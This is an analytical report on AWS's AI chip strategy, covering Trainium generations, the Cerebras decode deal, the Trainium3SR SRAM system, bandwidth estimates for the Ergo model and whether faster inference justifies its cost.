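Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, in 2015 for an estimated $350 million to $400 million. The group designs Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, the cards that handle networking and security in AWS servers. It also designs two families of AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium. AWS also rents out Nvidia's GPUs.

| AI chip | Main use at AWS | Position in spring 2026 |
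|---|---|---|
| Inferentia2 | Low-cost inference | In service |
| Trainium2 | Training and inference | Largely sold out |
| Trainium3 | Training and inference | Shipping since the start of the year, with nearly all capacity spoken for |
| Trainium4 | Training and inference | About 18 months from broad availability |
| Nvidia GPUs | Training and inference, often for customers who ask for them by name | More than 1 million on the way |

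Trainium's main advantage was cost. Jassy wrote that Trainium2 gave about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 improved on that by another 30% to 40%. These are the seller's own figures, but *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) later found in tests that Trainium3 matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token. CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’* quoted Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, praising the chip at its launch in December 2025. Three months later AWS agreed to install another company's inference chip, which is consistent with Garman's claim only if he meant the best value and not the highest speed.

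Low cost and high output speed come from different properties of the hardware. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 had nearly four times the arithmetic speed of Trainium2 per chip and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. Trainium2 was still highly competitive on bandwidth per dollar after counting the full cost of owning and running the systems. Cheap bandwidth lowers the price of a token when many users share the chips, but it does much less for the speed a single user gets.

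Anthropic helped steer Trainium in this direction. Ontiveros and colleagues describe it as heavily involved in the design, and they link its choice of Trainium to its plans for reinforcement learning, training in which a model generates many answers and learns from how they score. This requires enormous numbers of tokens at low cost, and usually no one is waiting for any particular answer. It would be natural for a chip shaped by such a customer to favor throughput, although Amazon has not described its priorities in those terms.

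Demand for AWS's own Trainium chips was strong, so weak sales don't explain why it turned to Cerebras. By mid-2026 Anthropic was running Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses Trainium3 to serve customers. In its first-quarter results, Amazon said that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that OpenAI's commitment of about 2 gigawatts would begin to ramp up in 2027. Trainium commitments totaled more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

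In March, AWS lacked a chip with enough SRAM to hold a model's weights during decode, and it had not announced plans for one. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) calls such a chip, Trainium3SR, one of the biggest surprises of AWS's December conference, though Xie, Ahmad and Chu had told their subscribers about it in early October. Since chips take years to design, Annapurna was almost certainly working on Trainium3SR when AWS signed with Cerebras. AWS had no such chip to sell yet, but that doesn't mean it was unable to build one.

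The next regular Trainium would not have filled the gap either. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Garman as saying that Trainium4 will have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3, with the first systems entering production in the second half of 2027. That would increase bandwidth from 4.9 to 24.5 terabytes per second and raise one chip's ceiling for the dense 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits from 35 to 175 tokens per second. A WSE-3 would still have more than 850 times the bandwidth of a Trainium4.

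### Why AWS did not rely on Nvidia alone

Jassy answered in the April letter that Trainium would lower Amazon's costs. At scale, he expected it to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to add several percentage points to AWS's operating margin compared with relying on other companies' chips for inference. He compared this to the earlier shift in ordinary processors. He wrote that virtually all work on those processors ran on Intel chips until Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018, and that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, AWS's server rental service, now use Graviton.

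This is a good argument for Trainium, but it also counts against buying from Cerebras, which has to make a profit on its machines too. AWS can accept paying for that profit more easily on a premium service than on the bulk of its inference, so it keeps the cheap, high-volume work on its own chips and pays an outside supplier only for output it can sell at a higher price.

AWS also had reason to worry about depending on one supplier. Jassy wrote that virtually all AI work so far had run on Nvidia's chips. A company in that position has a lot of influence over prices and delivery times, and a second source of fast chips would strengthen AWS's bargaining position. This motive is a reasonable inference, but Jassy himself wrote about price-performance, not bargaining.

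By March, Nvidia was moving toward split inference too. In December 2025 it had signed a licensing deal with Groq, a startup whose chips also keep models in SRAM. Nellis, reporting for Reuters on the day of the AWS announcement, put the price at $17 billion (IEEE ComSoc has $20 billion). He wrote that analysts expected Nvidia to present a system combining its GPUs with Groq's chips the following week. The Groq deal supports Burke's technical point, because Nvidia had the most to gain from GPUs doing everything and still paid billions for a different kind of chip. The deal also meant that AWS could have waited and bought a fast system from Nvidia, its largest outside supplier.

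When Nellis asked Amazon about this, the company replied that the timeline for Nvidia's pairing "remains unclear", while its own program was "just months away from running production workloads". The AWS service has since been delayed to early 2027, which weakens the point about timing. Amazon also said it could not yet compare the two in detail but expected its own service to be better value. It gave no figures to support this.

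AWS kept buying Nvidia GPUs for other work. In its first-quarter results, Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium, and that it would deploy more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs starting in 2026. Jassy said on the earnings call that Amazon would "continue to order substantial quantities" from Nvidia, MarketBeat reported. In his keynote on 1 December, Garman said AWS had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and planned to add 2 million more over the next two years. AWS began renting out its P7 servers, which use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation, the same day. Garman said their inference performance was two and a half times that of the previous GB300 systems.

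These purchases make sense because AWS sells computing in two ways. Customers who rent servers choose the chip, and many have years of software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Chen and Patel liked using Trainium3 but found its software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". On Bedrock, AWS chooses the chip. In an April interview with the newsletter Stratechery, Garman said OpenAI's models on AWS would run on a mix of Trainium and GPUs, with more on Trainium over time. AWS will add Cerebras's chips to that mix.

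### Why AWS did not wait for its own chip

Neither Brown nor Bshara explained why AWS bought a fast decode chip instead of waiting to build its own. Two reasons fit the facts, but both are inferences.

One reason is time to market. In March, AWS expected to launch the Cerebras service within months, and it had given no date for a fast chip of its own. Amazon's reply to Nellis suggests that it cared about being early, though it was comparing itself with Nvidia, not with its own chip group. AWS ended up gaining little time, because Trainium3SR went into limited preview on 1 December, before the Cerebras service was ready. The March agreement was still a sensible precaution, since new chips often run late and Cerebras's machines already worked.

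The other possible reason is that AWS could learn how many customers would pay for fast output before manufacturing its own chip for it in volume. Jassy wrote in his letter that AWS pays for chips and other equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, and that chips stay useful for five to six years. If AWS filled data centers with decode hardware and few customers wanted it, the loss would last for years, because SRAM chips have few other uses. Leasing the first Cerebras systems limits that risk. Burke suggests watching how many customers move from standard Bedrock to the premium tier, and AWS will see those numbers first.

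The order of events fits this second reason poorly, because AWS went ahead with its own SRAM system without the sales figures from such a trial. It may have learned enough from other sources, such as Anthropic's faster service or Cerebras's sales to OpenAI, or it may never have planned to wait for the results. The lease still protects AWS if demand for Cerebras's version disappoints, but that is a narrower benefit than learning whether to build a fast chip at all.

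Garman told Stratechery that AWS wants customers to be able to pick the best product and that it counts a partner's success on AWS as its own. But he was talking mainly about models and software. Chips are part of the infrastructure layer, where he said "we do lean in pretty heavily on the stuff that we build". By his account, then, Cerebras is an exception to how AWS usually works, and AWS needed a more specific reason for the deal than a general preference for working with partners.

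Amazon's structure may have made the exception easier. Xie and colleagues explain that since December 2025, Annapurna has belonged to a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman. Annapurna also keeps its own profit-and-loss accounts. AWS's managers could therefore treat it as one supplier among several. Still, Bshara's public support for the deal suggests that the chip designers did not see Cerebras as a threat.

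### The cost of running a second kind of hardware

One objection is that every additional type of chip brings its own software, spare parts, maintenance and faults. Chen and Patel report that Amazon devotes up to 80,000 processor cores to automated quality tests for Trainium alone, and they still ran into bugs. With the joint system, engineers have to prepare each new model twice, once for prefill on Trainium and once for decode on the wafer. Both versions must use exactly the same KV cache format, or the wafer will misread what Trainium sends.

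Cerebras acknowledged the difficulty in March, when it called disaggregated inference "a deep technical undertaking spanning AI hardware, models, and infrastructure". AWS adds its own requirements. It promised that the CS-3 systems would run under Nitro with the same security and isolation between customers as its other servers, and it insists on using its own network, EFA. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AWS brought Nvidia systems to market later because it had to customize them for EFA, which still performed worse than the leading alternatives, though the newest version had narrowed the gap.

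The postponed launch fits this history, though neither company has given a cause. If engineering problems caused the delay, they are probably in the parts specific to AWS, since the split design that Talpade describes already works with AMD's GPUs. Solving such problems takes time only once, and later Cerebras systems at AWS would benefit from the work.

Supporters of the deal can also reply that the software burden is smaller than it looks. Garman told Stratechery that a handful of models account for the vast majority of inference, and that few customers program AI chips directly. AWS could therefore prepare a few popular models for the wafers and leave the rest on Trainium. It also has experience running different kinds of hardware, since it already operates Nvidia GPUs alongside its own chips. But most of the engineering cost doesn't depend on how many wafers AWS installs. A small deployment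 would spread that cost over few tokens and make each one expensive, which weakens the case for Cerebras as a cheap trial.

Trainium's popularity makes the Cerebras service more expensive for AWS to offer. Jassy wrote in April that AWS was turning away demand because it lacked capacity, and that customers had already claimed nearly all of Trainium3. AWS could use the power and floor space it gives to Cerebras systems for other chips that it could rent out immediately. The joint service also needs Trainium servers for prefill, and other customers are waiting for those servers. To come out ahead, AWS has to charge enough for fast output to cover the cost of the wafers and replace the income it gives up on Trainium.

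## The case that Cerebras is a stopgap until AWS's own fast chip is ready

On 1 December, AWS showed that it could build a fast system without Cerebras. Like the March design, Trainium3SR runs prefill on Trainium3 and decode on a chip that holds the model in SRAM, but it uses Amazon's own chip instead of Cerebras's wafer. This suggests that AWS will need Cerebras only until it has enough of its own chips. AWS has not said so, however, and the analysts who supply parts of the argument were writing about Amazon's chip business in general.

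### What Amazon announced

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open-weight model it released the same day. Reuters' *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026) describes Ergo as a model for agentic coding and professional work. Amazon says Ergo generates just over 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone. Dotson reports that similar models generally run at less than half that speed. When the SRAM chip handles decode, Amazon says Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026) attributes the higher figure to a "Turbo mode", so customers may end up selecting a speed setting rather than a chip.

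Trainium3SR is in limited preview, which usually means only some customers can use it. Amazon says it will add capacity over the next few months.

*Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Dolejš's report for the Czech site Computertrends, describes the system as two chips, one scale-up network and one software development kit. A scale-up network links chips closely enough that they can run a model as if they were one large chip. EFA, which will connect Trainium to Cerebras's machines, links separate systems and is slower. The single software kit should also save work, since engineers have to prepare each model for the Cerebras service twice, once for Trainium and once for the wafer. Amazon argues that controlling all these parts lets it optimize inference in ways it could not with separate components. It plans to adapt more Bedrock models to the system, including models from partners.

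Amazon has disclosed much less about the SRAM chip. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists Trainium3SR among the main announcements but gives no specifications. Three days after the launch, Xie and colleagues wrote that Amazon still had not released details about the chip. Its SRAM capacity, its memory bandwidth and the number of chips in a system can therefore only be estimated.

### What Ergo's speed implies about the hardware

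Ergo's design is public, which makes rough estimates possible. Xie and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. It sends a token to 8 of 256 experts and to one more that processes every token. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model occupies 550 GB, and generating one token for one user means reading 27.5 GB. (At 8 bits, all of these amounts double. Amazon may use either.)

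When many people use the system at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips must read more of the model at each step. If experts were chosen at random, 100 users would together need about 96% of them, and the system would read nearly all 550 GB to give each user one more token.

| Users served at once | Data read per step | Bandwidth needed for 400 tokens per second each | Bandwidth needed for 2,200 tokens per second each |
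|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 GB | 11 TB/s | 60.5 TB/s |
| About 100 | Nearly 550 GB | About 220 TB/s | About 1,210 TB/s |

A group of 64 Trainium3 chips can read about 314 terabytes per second. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists 706 terabytes per second for the largest Trainium3 server, which works out to 144 chips. On paper, ordinary Trainium3 hardware can give 100 people 400 tokens per second each. It also has enough bandwidth to give one person 2,200 tokens per second, but delays when chips exchange results would probably prevent that. Even the largest server lacks the bandwidth to give 100 people 2,200 tokens per second each.

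SRAM is therefore most useful for serving many people at high speed, which would also make the service affordable. Amazon's figure of 2,200 does not show whether Trainium3SR can do this, because Amazon did not say how many users it applies to. The estimates also assume that the model generates one token per pass, but operators can raise output speed without more bandwidth by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together.

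Fitting the model into SRAM is harder than reading it quickly. The WSE-3 has 58 times the area of Nvidia's B200 and holds 44 GB. A B200-sized chip that gave the same share of its area to memory would hold about 0.76 GB, so storing Ergo would take about 725 of them. With twice as much memory per chip, Amazon would still need more than 360, compared with 13 of Cerebras's wafers. Unless Amazon's chip is unusually large or the system keeps some weights outside SRAM, one copy of Ergo probably takes up hundreds of chips.

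Those chips also have to exchange partial results quickly. At 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes 0.45 milliseconds. On ordinary chips running Llama 3 70B, the exchanges alone would take about 0.36 milliseconds per token, leaving little time for anything else. Amazon's scale-up network may therefore have contributed as much to the result as its SRAM did.

Ergo's attention design makes the task easier. Three of every four attention layers use only a window of recent tokens, so the system can discard older keys and values in those layers and keep the whole conversation only in the remaining quarter. With a long prompt, this shrinks the KV cache to little more than a quarter of its usual size. With this design, the 33 GB cache from the Llama 3 70B example would fall to about 8 GB, which is quicker to send to the decode chip and takes up less SRAM there.

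Ergo might also run well on Cerebras's hardware. Xie and colleagues note that it uses a function called squared ReLU between some of its calculations, and they know of no other open frontier model that uses it. The function turns every negative number into zero, and Cerebras designed its wafer to skip multiplications by zero.

At 2,200 tokens per second, Amazon's system is in the same range as the CS-3. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Xie works, gave 2,000 as a realistic CS-3 speed on frontier models, and Cerebras reported 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these speeds are for different models, and Amazon chose the one it demonstrated. Anyone can download Ergo, so Cerebras could make a much fairer comparison by running it on a CS-3 or CS-4 and publishing the speed.

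### Why AWS would favor its own chip

Cost is the main reason AWS might replace Cerebras with its own chip. When AWS uses a Cerebras system, it pays for Cerebras's profit as well as the hardware. Xie and colleagues quote Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's saying, "your margin is my opportunity", to explain why Amazon could undercut other chipmakers. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Graviton5 as custom silicon march continues* applies the same idea to Trainium, Graviton and the Nova models. Neither source was discussing Cerebras, but the reasoning easily applies to it.

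The parts for a CS-3 and its memory server cost an estimated $450,000. If, as an illustration, Cerebras kept 40% of the sale price as gross profit, it would charge $750,000. The 13 systems needed to hold Ergo would then cost AWS $9.75 million, of which $3.9 million would be Cerebras's margin. AWS would get some of this back through its warrant to buy Cerebras shares, but only if it bought a lot more than it first leased.

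Avoiding that margin might not save AWS money, because several hundred Amazon chips and the network to connect them might cost more than 13 wafers or serve fewer people. However, AWS's position has changed since last March. Amazon has already spent much of the money needed to design its chip and cannot recover it by buying from Cerebras. AWS is now choosing between paying Cerebras's price and paying to manufacture more of the chips Amazon has already designed.

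The timing also fits the stopgap view. Chips take years to develop, so Amazon had probably started on its SRAM chip before AWS signed with Cerebras. AI is beginning to shorten the design stage. Dolejš reports that Amazon's AI agents ran hundreds of design experiments at once and finished in about a week what had taken engineers months, producing a circuit nearly 30% more energy-efficient. But that was only one circuit, and faster design doesn't shorten manufacturing.

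AWS therefore probably negotiated with Cerebras when it had reason to expect an alternative of its own. The terms suit a buyer in that position because AWS leases the first systems and can buy more, but has no known obligation to do so. They would equally suit a cautious buyer that expected no alternative of its own, so they are only weak evidence of what AWS intended.

Switching is even easier on Bedrock, because AWS chooses which chip runs each model. AWS could move a model from a CS-3 to Trainium3SR overnight, and customers would have no reason to object if speed, price and answers stayed the same.

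Amazon's chip business also has a financial reason to want fast decode to run on Trainium3SR, because decode on a CS-3 adds to Cerebras's business instead. Annapurna keeps separate profit-and-loss accounts, and Jassy said on the second-quarter earnings call that chip revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year, as Amazon recounts in a history of the business.

### Chip sales to other companies, and Trainium4

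Amazon also plans to sell Trainium chips to companies for use in their own data centers. Until now, customers have had to rent them through AWS. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that sales will start in late 2027 and that Jassy expects a multibillion-dollar business. Xie and colleagues specify that he was referring to Trainium3.

This strengthens Amazon's case for having its own decode chip. A company that buys Trainium3 and wants faster output would need a second system. Amazon could sell it Trainium3SR alongside Trainium3, or leave it to find a decode supplier such as Cerebras. Selling both would earn Amazon more and spread Trainium3SR's design cost over more chips. But Amazon has announced outside sales only for Trainium3, so the idea that it would sell both is a guess.

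Sales of Trainium chips to outside companies could also help Cerebras. Its software for partners can connect the wafer to a prefill system of the customer's choice, so a company that owned Trainium3 chips could buy the decode hardware from Cerebras. By then, AWS and Cerebras will have done the hard engineering of connecting the two systems. Whether Cerebras could reuse that work elsewhere depends on the exclusivity terms in its AWS agreement, which are not public.

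Trainium4, the next general-purpose chip in the family, is due in AWS data centers in the second half of 2027. Haranas quotes Garman as saying it will have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit arithmetic speed, five times its memory bandwidth, twice its memory and twice its power efficiency. Garman said the chip was performing better than AWS had projected a year earlier.

Trainium4's fivefold increase in memory bandwidth over Trainium3 could narrow the gap between ordinary Trainium chips and SRAM systems. If the time per token depended only on reading memory, Ergo would go from 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 to 2,000 on Trainium4, almost as fast as on Trainium3SR. The real gain will be smaller, because more bandwidth does not shorten the delays between chips. Suppose reading memory takes half of the current 2.5 milliseconds per token. Trainium4 would cut that half from 1.25 milliseconds to 0.25,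 for a total of 1.5 milliseconds per token, or about 670 tokens per second. That would be fast enough for some customers who now need an SRAM chip, so it would reduce the market for both Trainium3SR and Cerebras.

Trainium4 should also be much better at prefill, which depends on arithmetic, and that helps whichever chip does the decode. Its KV cache compression, however, may favor Amazon's own decode chips. Dolejš describes a method called Computed Permutation Trellis Coding, which made the cache 3.5 times smaller in Amazon's internal tests without hurting the model's quality. The 33 GB cache in the Llama example would shrink to 9.4 GB, and a CS-3 could receive it in about 0.06 seconds instead of 0.22. But the decode chip has to read the compressed format, or something has to convert it first. Amazon can build the format into its future decode chips, while Cerebras would have to add support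 for a format that Amazon controls.

### Why AWS may keep both

"Stopgap" is a slightly odd word for Cerebras's role now that Trainium3SR has arrived first. Under the March schedule, Cerebras would have been the only supplier of very fast output on Bedrock for most of 2026. After the delay, its service may become available at about the same time as a larger supply of Trainium3SR. If AWS goes ahead with the launch in early 2027, it will be because it wants a second source of fast output, and that reason will still apply after Trainium3SR leaves preview.

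AWS appears to have been doing technical work on the launch shortly before its conference. On 17 November, Talpade named AWS first among the early partners with access to Cerebras's software for splitting inference. AWS probably uses the version that covers only decode, because it has its own prefill chip and network. That version includes a simulated Cerebras decode system, so a partner's engineers can test their side of the connection before they have a wafer. However, giving a partner software costs Cerebras very little and does not mean AWS had ordered more hardware.

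Talpade did not say when the service would launch on Bedrock. He wrote that Cerebras plans to deploy split inference across "hundreds of megawatts" by the end of 2027. That total includes both Cerebras's own cloud and its partners' data centers, and he did not give AWS's share. The most recent launch date is still the first quarter of 2027, which Cerebras announced in August, before Amazon revealed its own system.

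Since 1 December, neither company appears to have explained how the two products will fit together. Amazon's news brief from the conference has no entry for Cerebras, though the joint service should be only weeks or months from launch. Amazon may simply have wanted to promote its own products at its own event.

The shortage of fast capacity is a better reason to expect AWS to keep both systems. Trainium3SR is only in preview, and if each copy of a large model needs hundreds of new chips, supply could stay tight for some time. Cerebras can deliver machines it already manufactures. As long as customers want more fast output than Amazon's chips can produce, AWS can earn money from both, even if the Cerebras system costs more.

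This argument, however, depends on whether AWS is short of chips or of power and space. Talpade cites Goldman Sachs estimates that demand for AI inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data center capacity will grow only 2.2-fold, so each megawatt would have to deliver about 11 times as much inference. Cerebras uses these estimates to argue for its efficient split design, but they could also count against it. A Cerebras system adds to AWS's capacity if chips are scarce, but if power and space are scarce, it takes the place of other hardware, and AWS will install whichever machine earns the most per megawatt. Neither company has published the figures needed to compare the machines on that basis.

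AWS has also sold its own chips and Nvidia's side by side for years. "We want to have all of those available," Garman told Bloomberg in December 2025, in an interview quoted in Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025). He said that some jobs suit Trainium best and others suit Nvidia's GPUs. AWS also works closely with Nvidia on hardware, although the two companies compete. According to Amazon, it is designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, so that GPU and Trainium servers can share the same type of rack.

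But Nvidia's position at AWS is safer than Cerebras's would be. AWS would lose customers whose software depends on Nvidia's GPUs if it stopped offering them, but Bedrock customers don't need to ask for Cerebras. Cerebras will keep its place only if it is faster or cheaper than Trainium3SR, runs a model that Trainium3SR does not, or is available when Trainium3SR has sold out.

Cerebras may well meet at least one of those conditions for a while. In the week of the launch, The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* called AWS a laggard in both AI chips and models. Xie and colleagues are more positive and think Trainium3 is finally proven, but its success does not show how reliable Amazon's first SRAM system will be. Cerebras has sold wafer systems for years and already runs very large models for paying customers. AWS would take a risk by dropping a working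 supplier before its own system had been through a year of heavy use.

The evidence supports part of the stopgap view. AWS now has the means and the motive to favor its own chip, and Cerebras will probably get a smaller share of Bedrock's fast output than it could have hoped for in March. But this does not mean AWS will drop Cerebras once Trainium3SR is widely available.

### What would decide the matter

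The most useful evidence will be which models AWS runs on which hardware. Amazon's Ergo model was an easy choice as the first to run on Trainium3SR because Amazon made it. In the March announcement, AWS promised to offer Nova and open-weight models on Cerebras. If AWS now puts the fast versions of those on Trainium3SR too, little of the original plan will remain for Cerebras.

Models from other developers matter more because they account for much of the demand on Bedrock. Anthropic helped design Trainium and already runs Claude on it at very large scale, so Trainium3SR would be the natural chip for a faster Claude on AWS. It is harder to predict which chip AWS would use for faster OpenAI models. Cerebras already serves GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, so its engineers have done much of the work of adapting the model to the wafer. But OpenAI has also committed to using 2 gigawatts of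 Trainium, which gives Amazon a good reason to adapt the model to its own chip. If AWS chose Cerebras for a fast version of an OpenAI model after Trainium3SR was available in quantity, the stopgap view would be hard to defend.

AWS may not disclose which chip processes a given request. Orders for more systems would be easier to see, because Cerebras must report its finances to investors. In August, its $25 billion of remaining performance obligations included nothing from AWS. A large AWS contract in a later filing would suggest a lasting role for Cerebras, although a lease might not be counted in those obligations. The warrant may be a better indicator, because if Cerebras reported that much of it had vested, AWS would almost certainly have expanded the deal.

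If AWS ordered the newer CS-4, whose replaceable network module could take AWS's own EFA cards, that would also suggest Cerebras is more than a stopgap. AWS would have little reason to pay to adapt a second generation of Cerebras hardware for a service it expected to close soon.

Whether Cerebras is a stopgap may not be clear until 2028. The initial lease lasts more than a year, and if it starts around the planned launch, AWS will not have to decide whether to renew it until spring 2028 at the earliest. By then, Trainium4 and Cerebras's fifth-generation system should both be available, and AWS will have about a year of sales figures for fast output.

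## Whether faster output is worth its higher cost

AWS will soon have two systems for generating very fast output, and both depend on customers who will pay extra for speed. Skeptics expect few customers to do so. A company summarizing a million documents cares much more about the total bill than about whether each summary takes two seconds or ten. That bill depends on the cost per token, which rises when a machine serves fewer people at once to give each of them faster output.

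Recent price cuts show how hard AI companies compete on that cost. In September, OpenAI priced output at $0.50 per million tokens for its small model, GPT-6 Luna, and $10 for the mid-range GPT-6 Sol. Both prices are half or less of what their predecessors cost, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). At the top of the range, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each cost 20% less than their predecessors.

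The price list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives a 50% discount for the slower Batch and Flex services, which suggests that some customers don't need fast output. When OpenAI cut other prices in July, it wrote that complex work could run faster "when the premium is justified", presenting speed as the exception. Still, AI companies don't publish how their sales divide between cheap and fast output, so outsiders can't confirm that most customers choose based on price.

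### Why speed raises the cost per token

An operator can speed up each user's output on a given set of chips by serving fewer users at once. Suppose the chips cost $50 an hour to run. To generate one more token for every user, they take 10 milliseconds to read the model's weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds to read each user's KV cache.

| Users at once | Output speed per user | Throughput | Cost per million tokens |
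|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 tokens/s | 7,500 tokens/s | $1.85 |
| 100 | 50 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s | $2.78 |
| 10 | 91 tokens/s | 909 tokens/s | $15.28 |
| 1 | 99 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s | $140 |

In a hypothetical example, cutting the number of users a chip serves at once from 100 to 10 makes output 1.8 times as fast and 5.5 times as expensive. Cutting it from 10 to 1 adds almost no speed, because reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Real chips with HBM show the same pattern.

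SRAM chips avoid most of that 10-millisecond delay, but their small memory limits how many users can share them. In May, Xie and colleagues estimated that a customer could buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 for the price of 24 CS-3 systems. The racks would hold about 100 terabytes of HBM, while the CS-3s would hold about 1 terabyte of SRAM. CS-3s are therefore an expensive way to generate text at ordinary speeds, though they may be the cheapest way to generate it very fast.

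The premium AWS needs to charge for Cerebras output depends on how many tokens it gets per dollar spent on each type of chip. If a dollar spent on Cerebras wafers produces a sixth as many tokens as a dollar spent on Trainium3, AWS has to charge six times as much per token to earn the same revenue. If half the wafers' capacity also sits idle while Trainium3 is sold out, it has to charge twelve times as much. AWS and Cerebras have not published how the two chips actually compare in tokens per dollar.

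### How Trainium3 performs on coding-agent work

The case for slower output is unusually strong at AWS because Trainium3 generates it so cheaply. In late November, Chen and colleagues tested the chip with AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding agents' sessions against a server. This is more realistic than sending prompts of a fixed length, since an agent's requests grow as it reads files and collects test results. The team compared configurations ranging from serving many users slowly to serving a few quickly, and plotted performance per dollar against output speed. They used total cost of ownership, which includes both buying and running a system.

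At every speed on the curve, Trainium3 beat every other chip in the comparison except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin. Amazon's chip designers helped the team understand the hardware and check its experiments, so the tests were not fully independent, but SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code for anyone to inspect. The result is based on what the chips cost their owner, so Bedrock customers benefit only if AWS passes on the savings.

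The curve almost certainly stops well below the speeds Cerebras sells. In their May article, Xie and colleagues described Cerebras's output as "literally off the chart" compared with the chips in the same benchmark series, and their example of high speed on Nvidia hardware was 120 tokens per second. The Ergo demonstration, Amazon's showcase for Trainium3 without an SRAM chip, reached about 400 tokens per second. The tests are good evidence that AWS has one of the cheapest chips for ordinary speeds, but they don't show what it would cost to generate 750 or 2,000 tokens per second on a wafer, or whether customers would pay for it.

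Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 still has room to improve on time to first token, the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. This matters for the Cerebras service because most of that wait is prefill and queueing, and Trainium will handle prefill in the joint design. At 2,000 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes half a second, so a one-second wait before it starts would triple the total time. A long wait could therefore make the service feel slow even with the fastest decode chip available. The joint service may do better than these tests, since Trainium won't have to interrupt decode to process new prompts.

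### How much time an agent saves

Coding agents are the best argument for speed because their steps run one after another. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model generates 1,000 tokens in each. At 100 tokens per second, the 50,000 tokens take 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. At 2,000 tokens per second, they take 25 seconds.

The total also includes tool time, which the agent spends running tests, searching files or waiting for websites, whatever the speed of the chip.

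| Tool time per step | Total at 100 tokens/s | Total at 750 tokens/s | Total at 2,000 tokens/s | Gain from 100 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 s | 67 s | 25 s | 20× |
| 2 s | 600 s | 167 s | 125 s | 4.8× |
| 10 s | 1,000 s | 567 s | 525 s | 1.9× |
| 30 s | 2,000 s | 1,567 s | 1,525 s | 1.3× |

With 10 seconds of tool time per step, output that is 20 times as fast cuts the total time by less than half. But the multiples can understate the value of speed, because the customer saves 475 seconds in every row. Someone sitting at a screen may value those eight minutes as much in a half-hour task as in a shorter one.

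The first increases in speed save the most time. Generating 50,000 tokens takes 475 fewer seconds at 2,000 tokens per second than at 100. Going from 100 to 200 saves 250 of those seconds, while going from 750 to 2,000 saves only 42. This weakens the case for the very fastest services, including Cerebras's, because a customer can get most of the benefit from a moderately fast one.

Tool time is also a problem for AWS, because it limits how much of a task's total time a faster chip can save. On the same task, Ergo would need 125 seconds to generate its output on Trainium3 alone and 23 seconds with Amazon's SRAM chip. With 10 seconds of tool time per step, the totals would be 625 and 523 seconds, so the SRAM chip would save about 16%. With two seconds per step, it would save 45%. Customers whose tools respond quickly therefore have much more reason to pay for an SRAM chip, from Amazon or from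 Cerebras.

Cerebras's own tests, reported in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), show the effect of this fixed time. On GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, OpenAI's fast service on Cerebras hardware finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. That is a large gain on realistic work, but the fast service generates tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it ran at the full 14 times throughout, everything other than generating text took about 12% of the original time and about 65% of the shorter total. Doubling the output speed again would then have cut the remaining time by only 18%.

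Er's other comparison is less convincing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, the fast service took 11 hours 11 minutes and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours 27 minutes. The two models may write answers of different lengths, so hardware may account for only part of the gap. More importantly, the questions don't depend on one another, so a customer could run seven copies of the slower model in parallel and finish in about the same time without paying more per token.

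Many agents now divide their work in a similar way. Andy Hock, Cerebras's chief strategy officer, said that one question to an agent can set off a family of agents that coordinate with one another (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic workflows make speed a requirement, says Cerebras*). Hock took this as a reason to want speed. Speed does help when agents have to wait for each other's results, because the longest chain of dependent steps then determines when the work finishes. If the agents work independently, the customer can use more of them instead of faster ones.

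### What customers pay for speed

Feldman told an interviewer in July that "everybody wants fast results" (Anthony, 2026, *Inference speed gives Cerebras edge in AI infrastructure*), but prices are a better test of how much people want them.

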